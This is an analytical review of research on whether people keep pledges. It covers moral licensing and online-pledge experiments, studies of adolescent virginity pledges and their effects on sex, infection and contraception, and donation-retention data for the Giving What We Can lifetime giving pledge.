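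The closest thing to a replication concerns good deeds rather than plans. In *Symbolic Moral Self-Completion*, Susewind and Walkowitz (2020) borrowed Gollwitzer's procedure for two laboratory experiments. In the first, students endorsed proposals for improving university life, which is similar to signing a petition. Most of the proposals would help other people, such as better transport for students with disabilities. The experimenter read some students' choices aloud, while the others sealed theirs in an envelope. Everyone could then stay late and solve puzzles to help the researchers. Students whose choices were read aloud solved 6.7 puzzles on average, while those who used the envelope solved 11.3.

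In the second experiment, almost all of the 125 participants gave up €0.20 so that UNICEF would receive €2. Participants whose choice the experimenter had recorded in front of them later solved an average of 21.5 puzzles, compared with 29.1 for the others. The results of both experiments only just reached statistical significance, and the second had fewer participants than Susewind and Walkowitz had planned. But the two results agree, and both experiments measured real effort.

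Moral licensing means behaving less well after doing something good. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 experiments on it with 21,770 participants. After correction for journals' preference for positive results, the effect size was 0.51 when someone had observed the good deed and −0.01 when nobody had, so people seem to behave less well only if others saw the good deed. This mainly compares different experiments, and the ones without an observer may have differed in other ways, such as by taking place online. Still, it supports the idea of early credit much more strongly than the 2009 experiments do.

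Another meta-analysis, Ferguson (2024), combined 217 results from 31,242 people and found that a good deed reliably led to licensing only in studies that then measured bad behavior, such as cheating. A good deed did not reliably make people do less good afterward. If that is right, credit for signing might be more of a problem for pledges to refrain from something than for pledges to volunteer or donate.

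Token support for a cause is closer to signing a pledge. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza compared people who showed support in public with people who did so in private. In one study, they gave some passersby a poppy pin to wear in honor of veterans, gave others the pin in an envelope, and gave a third group no pin. All three groups could then donate. Those with the envelope gave more than those who wore the pin, who gave about as much as those with no pin. This result fits the foot-in-the-door experiments if public credit cancels out the usual effect of a first step.

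### One-click pledges

Online pledges make it very easy to get credit without doing anything. Critics call this slacktivism: support for a cause that takes almost no effort and achieves almost nothing. The usual example is an online campaign for the charity Heifer International that reached about 6.4 million people and brought in 30 donations. The low number of donations doesn't show that clicking "Like" stopped anybody from giving, because most of these people might never have given anyway.

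Chou, Hsu and Hernon (2020), in *From slacktivism to activism*, tested whether the way people sign an online pledge affects what they do. In a pilot study, all 93 students signed a pledge to support behavioral research, either by clicking "Like", typing their initials or writing their signature on the screen with a cursor. When the researchers later asked them for ideas on how to recruit participants, more than half offered none. Students who clicked "Like" gave 0.8 suggestions on average, those who typed their initials gave 1.0, and those who wrote their signature gave 1.8.

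The evidence for this difference is weaker than the paper's statistics imply. Chou and colleagues used a method that assumes people vary much less than these students did, which makes chance differences look more significant. In a plain comparison of the averages, the advantage of a signature over a click is about 1 suggestion, with a margin of error of 0.9.

They also asked 301 online workers why people fail to keep online pledges. The two most popular explanations were that people feel less accountable for them and less guilty about breaking them. These are only opinions, but they led Chou and colleagues to try giving signers an imaginary audience.

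At the start of a semester, university student volunteers pledged to attend their shifts on time and stay until the end of the term. Researchers randomly assigned them to make the pledge by clicking "Like", typing their own initials, or typing their initials and those of someone who had helped them become the person they were. Three months later, the center's records showed that the "Like" group had worked an average of 7.3 hours, the initials group 8.1, and the group with two sets of initials 9.1. The people whose initials the students added never heard about the pledge, so they could not have checked whether the students kept it.

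This is one of the few experiments on online pledges that followed real work for months, but the result is fragile. With about 44 people in each group, the 1.8-hour gap has a margin of error of more than 2 hours. It became statistically significant after Chou and colleagues adjusted for the volunteers' programs, age, sex and experience. They also left out eight students who had quit, and so had most clearly broken the promise to stay until the end of the term. Four were from the "Like" group and three from the group with two sets of initials. Everyone took some form of the pledge, so the experiment can't show whether even the best version was better than none.

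Two online experiments tested why the extra initials might help. In one, 329 people pledged to raise awareness of child hunger and then listed the steps they would take. Those who had dedicated the pledge to someone important to them listed 3.3 steps on average, compared with 2.4 for people who had added the initials of whoever came to mind and 2.7 for people who had typed only their own. In the other, adding the initials of someone important made people feel significantly more committed, but adding two random letters did not, so the extra typing doesn't seem to explain the difference. Neither experiment checked whether people kept their promises, and we would also expect longer lists from people who wanted to look good to somebody they admire.

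*Does Committing to Green Goals Always Lead to Impactful Action?* (Byrka, Sciara and colleagues, 2026), a review that Gollwitzer co-wrote, applies the identity theory to online activism. It suggests that posting about the environment can make people feel they are already living up to their ideals. It also cites a meta-analysis of whether one environmentally friendly act leads to another. The first act slightly strengthened people's intentions (effect size 0.17) but had no effect on what they did next (−0.03). This result counts against both the hope that a click leads people to take harder actions and the claim that it holds them back. However, an average near zero could hide some people who do more and others who do less.

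According to the review, online gestures can also spread a message and draw in people who would otherwise do nothing. An activist who feels like a failure might keep going because a post reminded her and her followers of what she had achieved. An online pledge could therefore be useful publicity even if it doesn't change the behavior of the person who posts it.

### Visible acts, specific promises and early credit

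The studies that favor announcing a promise differ from those that don't in several ways, so it is hard to be sure which difference matters. The most likely one is whether the audience will later see what the signer does. Visitors to the gym in India could watch the women on the noticeboard gain or lose weight, and patients can compare a prescription with the commitment that some clinicians post in their examination rooms. Gollwitzer's students had little reason to expect anyone to check. In the therapy experiment, one experimenter noticed the intention and a different one ran the video task. In the model's terms, $p$ was close to zero, so almost nothing offset any credit the students received.

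Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though. Hotel guests reused their towels without knowing that anyone was counting, and the families in Iowa kept saving gas after the newspaper dropped its plan to name them. In the law experiment, the woman who checked the students' intentions also gave them the cases and could see when they stopped, yet they worked less.

Those students may not have felt they were breaking a promise. They had said they would make the best possible use of educational opportunities in law, and someone who stops four minutes early can easily believe she has done that. The students in the therapy experiment had made a more specific statement about watching recordings, but the second experimenter told them the video was for a study of eye contact. The voters, by contrast, had promised to do one thing by a known date and could not half-keep that promise. The puzzles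 people solved after giving to UNICEF had no connection with the gift, so stopping early broke no promise.

Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested that stating how often or how well one will do something might prevent the loss of effort, because the audience can then check. They also proposed if-then plans, which name a situation and what the person will do in it. They tested neither idea, but elections provide some evidence. In the 2008 Pennsylvania primary, as Costa and colleagues describe, asking people whether they would vote had a weak effect on turnout. Also asking what time they would go and where they would be coming from had a larger effect.

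How much credit people receive for signing is the hardest of the three to judge. A student who signs a card on the way to class probably gets little admiration, while a well-known scientist who signs a pledge may get press coverage and colleagues' gratitude that same day. The evidence also conflicts on who is most at risk. In the 2009 experiments, only people strongly committed to their future profession reduced their effort after someone noticed their plans. Byrka and colleagues suggest that a strong commitment might instead protect people from moral licensing.

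An organization that collects pledges can ask for an act that an outsider could verify, set a date for it, and hold back part of the recognition. For example, it could publish the names of people who had kept the pledge a year later, rather than of those who signed. If the gym trial is a guide, it should also keep the promise on display until the act is due, which for a lifelong pledge would mean decades.

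## Virginity pledges and the people who take them

A virginity pledge is a public or written promise not to have sex until marriage. Unlike towel cards and gym noticeboards, it resembles a professional pledge in that it covers years of conduct, nobody enforces it, and keeping it can require the signer to give up a good deal. Researchers have also followed signers for five years or more. These studies compare people who chose to pledge with people who didn't, so most of the dispute about them is over how much of the difference in later behavior comes from selection rather than the pledge.

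### The pledge movement and the Add Health survey

The virginity pledge movement began in the United States in 1993 with True Love Waits, a campaign sponsored by the Southern Baptist Church. *Promising the Future* (Bearman and Brückner, 2001) describes a loose network of more than 80 organizations that held stadium rallies, sold pledge merchandise and ran summer camps for pledgers. By 1995, about 2.2 million American adolescents, or 12%, had pledged, according to *After the promise* (Brückner and Bearman, 2005).

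The federal government also counted an abstinence-only sex education program as successful if it produced many pledgers, whatever they did afterward, as Rosenbaum pointed out in her 2009 paper. Federal spending on these programs rose from $73 million in 2001 to $204 million in 2008.

Most of the research uses the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, known as Add Health. Its researchers selected 80 high schools and the middle schools that fed them, and interviewed 20,745 students at home in 1995. They interviewed 14,787 of them again in 1996, and 15,170 of the original group in 2001 and 2002, when most were between 18 and 24. For the sensitive questions, students in the first two rounds listened through earphones and typed their answers into a laptop, so that no parent or interviewer could overhear. In the third round, most participants also gave urine samples, which laboratories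 tested for sexually transmitted diseases, so researchers could measure infections without relying on participants' memory or honesty.

### Who signs

Pledgers differed from other teenagers before they pledged. Rosenbaum compared 289 teenagers who first reported a pledge in 1996 with 3,151 who did not. In 1995, all of them were at least 15, and none had had sex or pledged. In interviews that year, 64% of the future pledgers said they went to church every week, compared with 36% of the others. About 41% called themselves born-again Christians, compared with 19%, and 64% said they would feel guilty if they had sex, compared with 44%.

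More surprisingly, Bearman and Brückner found that teenagers in a romantic relationship had about 50% higher odds of pledging than similar teenagers who weren't in one. They attribute this to recruiters presenting the pledge as a token of true love. Some teenagers may also have pledged because they expected to be tempted, which would make the pledge look less effective than it was. But the large religious differences between pledgers and non-pledgers would make it look more effective.

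### The estimated delay in first sex

Bearman and Brückner followed 5,679 white, Asian and Hispanic adolescents who had not had sex by the first interview. They estimated how quickly these adolescents began having sex, and adjusted for religiosity, family type, grades, romantic relationships and about a dozen other traits. At any given time, pledgers who were still virgins started having sex at a rate 34% lower than similar non-pledgers.

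If half of the non-pledgers had started having sex by some date, a 34% lower rate would mean that about 37% of otherwise similar pledgers had. That gap of 13 percentage points would shrink later as nearly everyone in both groups started. The 34% is therefore not the share of pledgers who kept their promise because of the pledge.

Youth Today, covering the researchers' later work, put the delay in first sex at about 18 months. In the 2001 data, among non-Black adolescents who were virgins at the first interview, the gap between pledgers and non-pledgers was 15 months for girls and 20 for boys. The figure for boys compares the ages by which a quarter had had sex, because fewer than half of the male pledgers had. These are raw differences, so they partly reflect who chose to pledge.

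The pledge made no measurable difference among the 997 Black adolescents in the analysis. Bearman and Brückner warn against reading much into this, because Black teenagers in the survey tended to start having sex earlier. Excluding everyone who had already started left an unusual group, and a delay that showed up in the full sample disappeared.

The estimated effect also varied with age. Pledgers' rate was 21% lower than non-pledgers' before the age of fifteen and a half, 51% lower over the next two years, and 28% lower after that. Only the middle figure was statistically significant, and Bearman and Brückner concluded that the pledge works only at some ages. This slightly overstates the evidence, because a rough calculation from their published results suggests that the differences between the age groups could be due to chance.

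The statistical adjustment is a bigger worry. Bearman and Brückner measured religiosity and the other traits in the same interview in which teenagers reported having pledged, so they couldn't tell what pledgers had been like beforehand. They also left attitudes toward sex out of the final models because the survey didn't ask younger teenagers about them, though they say including these attitudes didn't change the results. The analysis covered only teenagers who were still virgins at the first interview, so it excluded pledgers who had already broken the promise by then.

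### How the number of pledgers in a school matters

The 2001 paper is best known for finding that the pledge worked only where there were some pledgers, but not too many. To get this result, Bearman and Brückner divided schools into two kinds. In "socially closed" schools, at least 83% of students' friendships and romances with the opposite sex were with others at the same school. The other schools, about 70% of the total, were "socially open".

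In open schools, a student who pledged alone started having sex as quickly as non-pledgers did. Each additional percentage point of schoolmates of the same sex who had pledged lowered a pledger's rate of starting to have sex by about 2%, so the rate would be about a third lower in a school where 20% had pledged.

In closed schools, the pattern was reversed. A school's only pledger started having sex at an estimated rate 61% lower than non-pledgers. The gap shrank as more students pledged and disappeared once slightly over 30% had. Beyond that point, pledgers started having sex faster than non-pledgers. Bearman and Brückner think these pledgers were catching up after an earlier delay, but they had only a snapshot of each school, so they couldn't observe this directly.

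Bearman and Brückner explain both patterns by calling the pledge movement an "identity movement". Its local groups offered members no material reward, only fellowship and a sense of being a certain kind of person. To sustain that identity, members need both fellow pledgers and outsiders to differ from. A lone pledger has no group, and a pledger in a school where everyone has signed doesn't stand out. They conclude that a policy of getting everyone to pledge would be self-defeating.

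Recruitment seemed to have a similar limit. A student's chance of pledging rose by about one percentage point for each percentage point increase in the share of same-sex schoolmates who had pledged, until that share reached about 40%. The chance then leveled off and began to fall.

The evidence for this attractive theory is thin. Only 14 schools had 30% or more pledgers, and eight of those were closed. Those eight schools contributed 141 students to the analysis, of whom 85 had pledged. When schools were not divided into open and closed, the share of pledgers did not significantly affect whether the pledge worked. The theory may well apply to professions, where you can learn more about people from a pledge that only a few sign than from one that every employee signs on the first day.

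No single kind of school showed both limits, too few pledgers and too many. In closed schools, the pledge seemed to work best for students who had no fellow pledgers at all, which fits poorly with the theory that the group sustains the promise. Those students may have had a church group elsewhere, but then it is hard to see why students in open schools, who had more friends outside school, got no benefit when they were the only pledgers.

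Another possible explanation is that a popular pledge attracts people who care less about it. Bearman and Brückner considered this, but found no feature of closed schools, including size, that would make their pledgers more varied. They also found that non-pledgers behaved no differently in schools with many pledgers. But they didn't know when each student had pledged, so they couldn't compare early signers with those who joined once the pledge was common. If late signers are less committed, early signers' behavior will be a poor guide to theirs.

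### Disease rates and the Heritage Foundation's reanalysis

Brückner and Bearman used the 2001–2002 interviews and urine samples from 11,471 people to test whether pledgers catch fewer sexually transmitted diseases, as one might expect if they wait longer to have sex. Of these people, 80% had never reported a pledge, 13% had reported one but later said they hadn't taken it (inconsistent pledgers), and 7% had reported one and never contradicted that report (consistent pledgers).

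| | Never pledged | Inconsistent pledgers | Consistent pledgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected with chlamydia, gonorrhea or trichomoniasis (%) | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Median age at first sex | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Had sex before marriage or before the interview if unmarried (%) | 90 | 79 | 61 |
| Used a condom the first time (%) | 59.7 | 54.9 | 54.6 |

The differences in infection could be due to chance ($p = 0.15$), and rates of human papillomavirus (HPV) among sexually active women were also similar. Yet consistent pledgers had run less risk, since they had been sexually active for 4.2 years on average, compared with 5.9 for people who never pledged, and had had fewer partners. Brückner and Bearman suggest that this didn't clearly protect them because pledgers were less likely to use a condom the first time they had sex and less likely to get tested, so an infection might go untreated for longer.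 In an editorial in the same journal, Fortenberry (2005) concluded that any protection the pledge had given adolescents was gone by young adulthood.

Johnson and Rector of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, disagreed. In *Adolescent Virginity Pledges, Condom Use, and Sexually Transmitted Diseases Among Young Adults* (2005), they accused Brückner and Bearman of treating a statistically insignificant difference as no difference. They pointed out that infection was 30% less common among male pledgers than among other men, and about 15% less common among female pledgers than among other women. They then reanalyzed the data using five measures of disease, adding diagnoses and symptoms people reported for the previous year. Pledgers did better on all five, and four of the differences were significant at the 95% level. They estimated that pledgers were about 25% less likely to have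 a disease than non-pledgers of the same race, sex and family background.

They were right about the statistics. An infection rate of 4.6% is a third lower than one of 6.9%, and with only 777 consistent pledgers, the original study could easily have missed a real difference. They were also right that infection at 22 is weak evidence about infection at 16.

Johnson and Rector's other measures include reported diagnoses, which make pledgers look healthier than they are, because people who don't get tested can't report a diagnosis. Women who hadn't pledged were nearly twice as likely as consistent pledgers to have been tested in the past year. Comparing people of the same race, sex and family background also leaves a lot of room for selection, because religious teenagers would probably have taken fewer risks even without a pledge. Even if pledgers do have fewer infections, the estimate doesn't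 show that the pledge is the reason.

The two sides also argued about whether pledgers technically kept their promise by substituting oral or anal sex for intercourse. Brückner and Bearman reported that 13% of consistent pledgers had had oral sex but not intercourse, compared with about 2% of people who never pledged. This gap is partly arithmetic, since a group in which fewer people have had intercourse will have more people in that category. The Heritage Foundation's *Adolescent Virginity Pledges and Risky Sexual Behaviors* noted that the evidence for the similar claim about anal sex came from just 21 people. Later studies that compared pledgers with similar non-pledgers found no sign of such substitution.

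The table also shows that the follow-through rate depends on who is counted. Among consistent pledgers, 39% had so far kept the promise. Including inconsistent pledgers lowers the figure to about 27%, because people who had broken the pledge were more likely to deny having taken it.

### Comparing pledgers with similar non-pledgers

Rosenbaum tried to correct for selection by matching pledgers with non-pledgers only on traits measured in 1995, before the pledge. The survey asked only teenagers aged 15 and older about their attitudes toward sex, so she excluded younger ones, which left the 289 pledgers and 3,151 non-pledgers described above.

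She first estimated each person's probability of pledging (their propensity score) from traits such as religion, family, attitudes and test scores. The average was 19% for future pledgers and 7% for the others. She then required an exact match on the two traits that had differed most between the groups: whether the person expected to feel guilty after sex, and whether they attended church or a youth group every week.

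Within those limits, she looked for the three non-pledgers closest to each pledger, preferably with nearly the same propensity score. She judged closeness by religious involvement, parents' religiosity, negative views of birth control and physical maturity. One non-pledger could match several pledgers, so she ended up with 645 matched non-pledgers rather than 867.

Rosenbaum checked the matching before looking at any outcomes. The groups showed no statistically significant differences on 128 measures, ranging from family income to whether friends knew how to use condoms. Chance alone would be expected to produce about six. After matching, for example, 64% of pledgers and 62% of their matches went to church weekly.

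She then compared what the two groups had done by 2001, five years after the pledge, when half of them were 22 or older.

| Outcome after five years | Pledgers (%) | Matched non-pledgers (%) | Difference in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever had intercourse | 72.7 | 76.2 | −3.6 (−9.6 to 2.4) |
| Unmarried and had had sex | 53.3 | 57.1 | −3.8 (−10.7 to 3.1) |
| Tested positive for chlamydia | 2.4 | 4.3 | −1.8 (−4.3 to 0.6) |
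| Tested positive for trichomoniasis | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 (−1.9 to 1.8) |
| Always used condoms in the past year* | 23.9 | 34.5 | −10.6 (−16.1 to −5.1) |
| Always used birth control in the past year* | 45.7 | 51.6 | −6.0 (−11.9 to 0.0) |
| Used birth control the last time* | 66.7 | 72.2 | −5.6 (−11.0 to −0.1) |

*Unmarried people who had had sex.

Nobody in either group tested positive for gonorrhea, and 20.4% of each group had married. Pledgers had slightly fewer past-year partners (1.09 compared with 1.20), but the groups did not differ significantly in their number of lifetime partners.

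Of the pledgers, 53% were unmarried and had had sex, so at most 47% kept the promise. Among the matched non-pledgers, 43% had also either married or not had sex. The estimated effect of pledging is the difference, about 4 points, but the true effect could be zero or as large as 11 points.

Rosenbaum argues that several biases should have made the pledge look more effective than it was. Pledgers have more reason to hide sexual activity, and many had probably taken an abstinence course, which might have had an effect of its own. Other biases would shrink a real effect somewhat, though they probably wouldn't hide a large one. Some of the matched non-pledgers had pledged, since 8.7% of them reported a pledge in 2001, and others may have pledged and disowned it before the 1996 interview.

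### Pledges that people deny or forget

By 2001, 82% of the pledgers in Rosenbaum's study said they had never pledged. She suggests that nearly all of them had come to see the promise as nonbinding.

Part of that number may come from a change in the question. Brückner and Bearman point out that the first two rounds of the survey asked about "a public or written pledge to remain a virgin until marriage", while the third asked whether people had ever *signed* a pledge to abstain from sex until marriage. Someone who had only made the promise aloud at a rally could truthfully answer yes to the earlier question and no to the later one.

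The change in wording can't explain everything, because many people changed their answer even when the question stayed the same. In her 2006 study, Rosenbaum compared answers from 1995 and 1996. Of the pledgers in that comparison (1,966, according to the Guttmacher Institute), 53% denied a year later that they had pledged. Those who had started having sex in the meantime were about three times as likely to deny it. Denial was also more common among those who no longer considered themselves born-again Christians, according to HealthDay's *Teens Likely to Deny Making Virginity Pledges After Sex*.

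Rosenbaum also found that 28% of teenagers who said in 1995 that they'd had sex, and who then took a pledge, said in 1996 that they had never had sex. The odds of such a reversal were almost four times as high for new pledgers as for others who had reported having sex.

It's hard to know whether people forget these promises or deny them. Surveys always produce some contradictory answers. Brückner and Bearman found that answers about pledging were about as consistent as one would expect for a moderately memorable event, and less consistent than answers about being expelled from school. But ordinary forgetting should affect people who kept the pledge as much as those who broke it. Since people who broke it were much more likely to deny having made it, at least some of them seem to have resolved the inconsistency by revising their account of the past rather than changing their behavior.

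Rosenbaum suggested that the pledge may not have meant much to many of the teenagers who took it (Harvard Gazette, 2006). A teenager who raises a hand at a rally with several thousand others may not feel that she has promised anything. A signer would find it much harder to deny a signature that anyone could look up online, but could still reinterpret what it meant.

### Why another matched study found a delay

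Martino, Elliott and colleagues (2008) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Virginity Pledges Among the Willing*. They used a different national survey that followed 1,461 virgins aged 12 to 17 in 2001, about a quarter of whom had already pledged. To make the two groups similar overall, they gave more weight to the non-pledgers who most resembled pledgers. They estimated that 33.6% of pledgers began having sex within three years, and that 42.4% would have done so if they had not pledged.

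That is an effect of 8.8 percentage points, much larger than those in the voting experiments. In *Virginity Pledges May Help Postpone Intercourse Among Youth* (2008), a press release from RAND, the research organization where Martino worked, he cautioned that pledges are unlikely to work if teenagers feel pressured into them.

The political scientist Tobin Grant discussed the disagreement in *Study: Abstinence Pledges Aren't Enough* (Christianity Today, 2009). He noted that the studies used different surveys, that RAND's included children as young as 12, and that Rosenbaum waited two years longer before comparing the groups.

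Chance could explain some of the gap between the studies. An effect of 8.8 points is just within Rosenbaum's margin of error for whether people had ever had intercourse. But Martino's figures imply that pledgers started having sex at a rate about 26% lower than similar non-pledgers. If that had been true of Rosenbaum's group for all five years, about 66% of her pledgers would have had intercourse by the end, compared with 76% of their matches, a gap of between 10 and 11 points and slightly outside her margin. Martino's estimate also has a margin of error, so this doesn't prove that the results conflict, but it suggests that something besides chance is involved.

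The effect of a pledge may fade with age. A pledge that helps a 15-year-old abstain for two difficult years might show a clear benefit at 18 and none at 22, when most of her friends are having sex and her youth group is far away. Bearman and Brückner's estimates are compatible with this, since the effect looked weaker after age seventeen and a half.

Age is a less convincing explanation for why Rosenbaum found so little. Leaving out the youngest teenagers would explain her result if the pledge worked mainly for them, but the largest effect in the 2001 study was at ages fifteen and a half to seventeen and a half, a range that includes many of the people she studied.

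The matching is probably the most important difference. Rosenbaum matched people on traits they had before anyone pledged. In the RAND survey, the teenagers had already pledged when researchers first measured their traits, so adjusting for those traits might hide some of the pledge's effect. But the survey also included only virgins, which left out anyone who had pledged and already had sex. The remaining pledgers had kept the promise for a while, so they would probably keep it more often than people who had just pledged.

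The pledge may therefore delay sex by a year or two for some teenagers. Rosenbaum's study is the better evidence on behavior five years later, and it gives little reason to think the pledge itself still has an effect by then.

### Religious commitment

Pledges might have a larger than average effect on people who strongly believe in what they promised. In *Why Virginity Pledges Succeed or Fail* (2014), Antoinette Landor and Leslie Simons reported that pledging was associated with more restrained sexual behavior among people strongly committed to their religion, and that merely taking part in religious activities didn't make the same difference.

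This fits Rosenbaum's finding that people who stopped identifying as born-again were more likely to deny their pledge, which suggests that a pledge lasts about as long as the belief behind it. The usual objection also applies, because two people who give the same answers about their faith may differ in how much they care about avoiding premarital sex, and the one who cares more is probably the one who signs.

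This matters less for predicting behavior. Asking signers every few years whether they still believe in the reasons for their pledge is a reasonable way to predict which of them will keep it.

### When a broken pledge leaves people unprepared

Some research suggests that the pledge did harm. Among 1,329 teenagers who had sex for the first time between the first two interviews, Bearman and Brückner found that pledgers' odds of using contraception on that occasion were about a third lower than those of similar non-pledgers. The explanation is that carrying a condom means planning for something a pledger has promised not to do.

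Breaking a virginity pledge didn't seem to hurt teenagers' self-esteem. Most groups of teenagers lost some after first having sex, but pledgers lost no more than others. The results for depression were similar.

It is less clear whether pledgers go on taking more risks. Five years after the pledge, Rosenbaum found a 10-point gap in consistent condom use. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, and the two groups held similar views on birth control before the pledge. She thinks abstinence courses may have persuaded pledgers that contraception doesn't work well. A 2004 congressional review found errors in 11 of 13 federally funded courses, mostly about the effectiveness of condoms and birth control. If she is right, some of the harm came from the courses rather than the pledge.

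Two other studies don't show a lasting gap. Brückner and Bearman found that pledgers in their early twenties were as likely as others to have used a condom the last time they had sex. Martino and colleagues found no difference in condom use among teenagers who had sex during the three-year study, though RAND noted that the survey didn't ask about the first time they had sex, when pledgers seem to be least prepared.

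*Broken Promises* (Paik and colleagues, 2016) found that young women who broke a pledge had a higher risk of HPV and of pregnancy outside marriage than women who had never pledged. Women who break a pledge are not a random sample of those who make one, so the comparison can't show how pledging affected pledgers as a whole. But it suggests how a pledge could lower risk for those who keep it and raise risk for those who break it, with little change in the average.

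The organizers knew that many pledgers would fail. True Love Waits published a booklet, *When True Love Doesn't Wait*, which advised pledgers who had had sex to get a medical examination and then pledge again, this time with a mentor. The booklet gave them a plan for what to do after a lapse, which most pledges lack, but it would not have helped them use a condom the first time they had sex.

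## How long people keep lifetime giving pledges

Members of Giving What We Can publicly promise to give at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities for life, whereas a virginity pledge ends at marriage. Nobody enforces the promise. About 10,000 people had signed by the end of 2025, according to Giving What We Can (2026). The average signer is about 30, and those who record their donations give around $8,500 a year.

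Keeping a lifetime giving pledge requires a larger sacrifice than anything in the oath or voting experiments, and it can take 35 working years. Some of the money is due every year, so a lapse shows quickly, at least among signers who report their donations.

### Donation records in the years after signing

In the 2023–2024 evaluation, Whitfield fitted a retention curve to the records of people who pledged between 2013 and 2023:

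$$P(t)=c+(y_0-c)(1-r)^t$$

Here $P(t)$ is the share of pledgers who record any donation $t$ years after signing. The share in the first year, $y_0$, is 59.4%. The share falls toward a floor, $c$, of 27.8%, and the part above the floor shrinks by $r$ = 48% a year. That part starts at 59.4 − 27.8 = 31.6 percentage points. A year later it is 31.6 × 0.52 = 16.4 points, so the share recording a donation is 27.8 + 16.4 = 44.2%.

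| Years since signing | Share recording a donation (%) | Drop since the year before, as a share of those recording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4 | |
| 1 | 44.2 | 26 |
| 2 | 36.3 | 18 |
| 3 | 32.2 | 11 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 7 |
| 5 | 29.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 27.8 | Under 1 |

About 41% of signers record no donations in their first year, which is the largest drop. Most of the remaining drop happens within three years, and the share recording donations then stays nearly flat.

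The drop-out rate may fall over the years because less committed people leave first, even if nobody becomes more committed. The same curve would appear if 41% of signers never recorded a donation, 28% recorded one every year for life, and about half of the others still recording them stopped each year. Either way, a signer who is still recording donations after five years is much more likely to continue than one who signed last month.

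Whitfield used the formula to predict what an average pledger would give by retirement at 65. Adding up the yearly shares over 35 years gives about 10.4 years with a recorded donation. At $8,491 a year, that comes to $88,000, compared with $297,000 if the average pledger recorded a donation every year.

About two thirds of the predicted $88,000 would arrive more than ten years after signing, but Whitfield had only about ten years of data. The prediction depends heavily on the assumption that the share of donors still giving stops falling. If 3% of the remaining donors dropped out each year after the fifth year, the total would be about a quarter lower. Whitfield acknowledges that the share could fall again, but notes that those who stay might give more as they get older, and assumes that the two effects roughly cancel out.

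The floor may also be too high because of how donations are recorded. A pledger can enter a monthly donation once, and until recently the system kept counting it unless the pledger canceled the entry. Someone who stopped giving years ago but forgot to cancel would still be recorded as giving. A preliminary analysis suggested that correcting this could reduce the estimate of recorded lifetime donations by 20% or more.

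The curve also includes pledgers who record a donation but give less than they pledged. Someone who earns $80,000 and records a gift of $50 counts toward it, although the pledge calls for $8,000.

### What pledgers who record nothing are doing

Pledgers can also give 10% without recording any of it. About 65% of the people who had pledged before 2023 recorded no donations for that year. Whitfield's team surveyed some of them, but only about one in ten replied. Of the 48 who did, 28 said they had given to highly effective charities. The average across all 48 respondents was $4,500. If everyone who recorded nothing had given that much on average, the records would have missed almost $25 million in one year.

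Whitfield found that implausible and suspected that people who had given were much more likely to reply. The team therefore tried again with 50 people who had recorded no donations and had not answered the first survey. They emailed all 50, then sent LinkedIn messages to 25 of those who didn't reply. Six people reported their 2023 donations, all as zero.

Whitfield's appendix combines the two surveys. If slightly over half of the one in ten who answered the first survey gave, and none of the others did, then only about 5% of the people without records were donating. Adding them to the 35% who did record something means that about 40% of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023. (The appendix then describes this as 40% who may *not* be giving, which should be 60%.)

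This estimate depends on very few people. Two others answered the second survey and said they had donated, but Whitfield left them out because they gave no amounts. One was unsure how much of the money had gone to highly effective charities. Counting the other as a donor would raise the estimate from about 38% to 47%, and counting both would raise it to 53%. If the people who answered the first survey were typical after all, the figure would be 73%. The second survey is good evidence against 73%, but it doesn't show which of the three lower figures is right.

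Most of the people who answered the second survey said they planned to give in the future or had no income to give from. The pledge was for a tenth of income, so those with no income had arguably not broken it. But Whitfield notes that people who still intend to keep a pledge are probably more willing to answer questions about it, so those who didn't answer may have been less committed.

In its 2026 strategy, Giving What We Can says that it can directly see donations from only about 30% of its pledgers. It has weak evidence that a large proportion of the rest are not meeting the pledge, and even weaker evidence, mostly anecdotes, that many of them are meeting it without reporting it. It plans to contact people who don't record donations and to make recording easier. Until it does, the follow-through rate for a typical year is uncertain by tens of percentage points, even though this is one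 of the best-documented lifetime pledges.

### How the estimates changed between 2014 and 2026

Giving What We Can's *Giving Review 2014* could confirm that 173 of the 386 members who had joined before 2014, or 45%, kept the pledge that year. Among the 200 who had recorded both their income and their donations, 80% kept it. The review treated these figures as the lower and upper limits on the share of all 386 who kept the pledge, which is reasonable, since members who report nothing are unlikely to do better than those who report.

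The organization knew of only 22 members who had formally resigned, three of them within two months of joining because they realized they could not give 10%. It estimated that about 5% of members dropped out each year. At that rate, 77% of those who start giving would still be giving five years later. But on the 2023–2024 curve, the number recording donations after five years is 49% of the number who record one in the first year.

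Wildeford (2019), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, checked the early estimates against surveys of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and supplies many of the pledge's signers. After excluding students and people who earned $10,000 or less, Wildeford found that 62% of self-described members had given at least 10% of their income in 2015, 54% in 2016 and 52% in 2017.

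Some people could have missed the target in one year because they gave more in another. When Wildeford averaged donations over 2015 and 2016, 69% of members reached 10%. Some respondents may also never have taken the lifetime pledge. Wildeford looked up 59 people who had missed the target and given their names, and found 48 of them on the member roster, so mistaken membership could explain only a small part of the shortfall.

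Readers suggested other reasons why members who kept the pledge might appear to fall short. One pointed out that the British tax year starts in April, so someone who gives exactly 10% every tax year might give 8% in one calendar year and 13% in the next. Another noted that the organization allows members who get no tax deduction to give 10% of their income after tax, which would look like less than 10% in the survey. Wildeford replied that about 22% of the members had given no more than 5% of their income in 2017, a gap that taxes could hardly explain.

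Jeff Kaufman made the opposite objection, that people who had signed and then drifted away from the movement probably hadn't taken the survey, so the true share who kept the pledge could be much lower. He suggested choosing 25 members at random and reaching them with handwritten letters, phone calls or messages from friends. The survey of 50 silent pledgers was a step in this direction, but only eight replied, so Kaufman's objection applied to it too.

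Julia Wise replied that Giving What We Can knew its earlier analysis was more optimistic than newer sources. She said the organization would remind members to record missing donations and then update its estimates.

The early members may also have been unusually committed. Wildeford notes that they had to mail in a paper form, while later members could sign online. According to the cohort figures in the 2014 review, 58% of members recorded a donation that year. By 2023, when there were about twenty times as many pledgers, the share was 35%. Easier sign-up may explain part of this decline, but staff may also have found it easier to follow up with a few hundred people than with several thousand.

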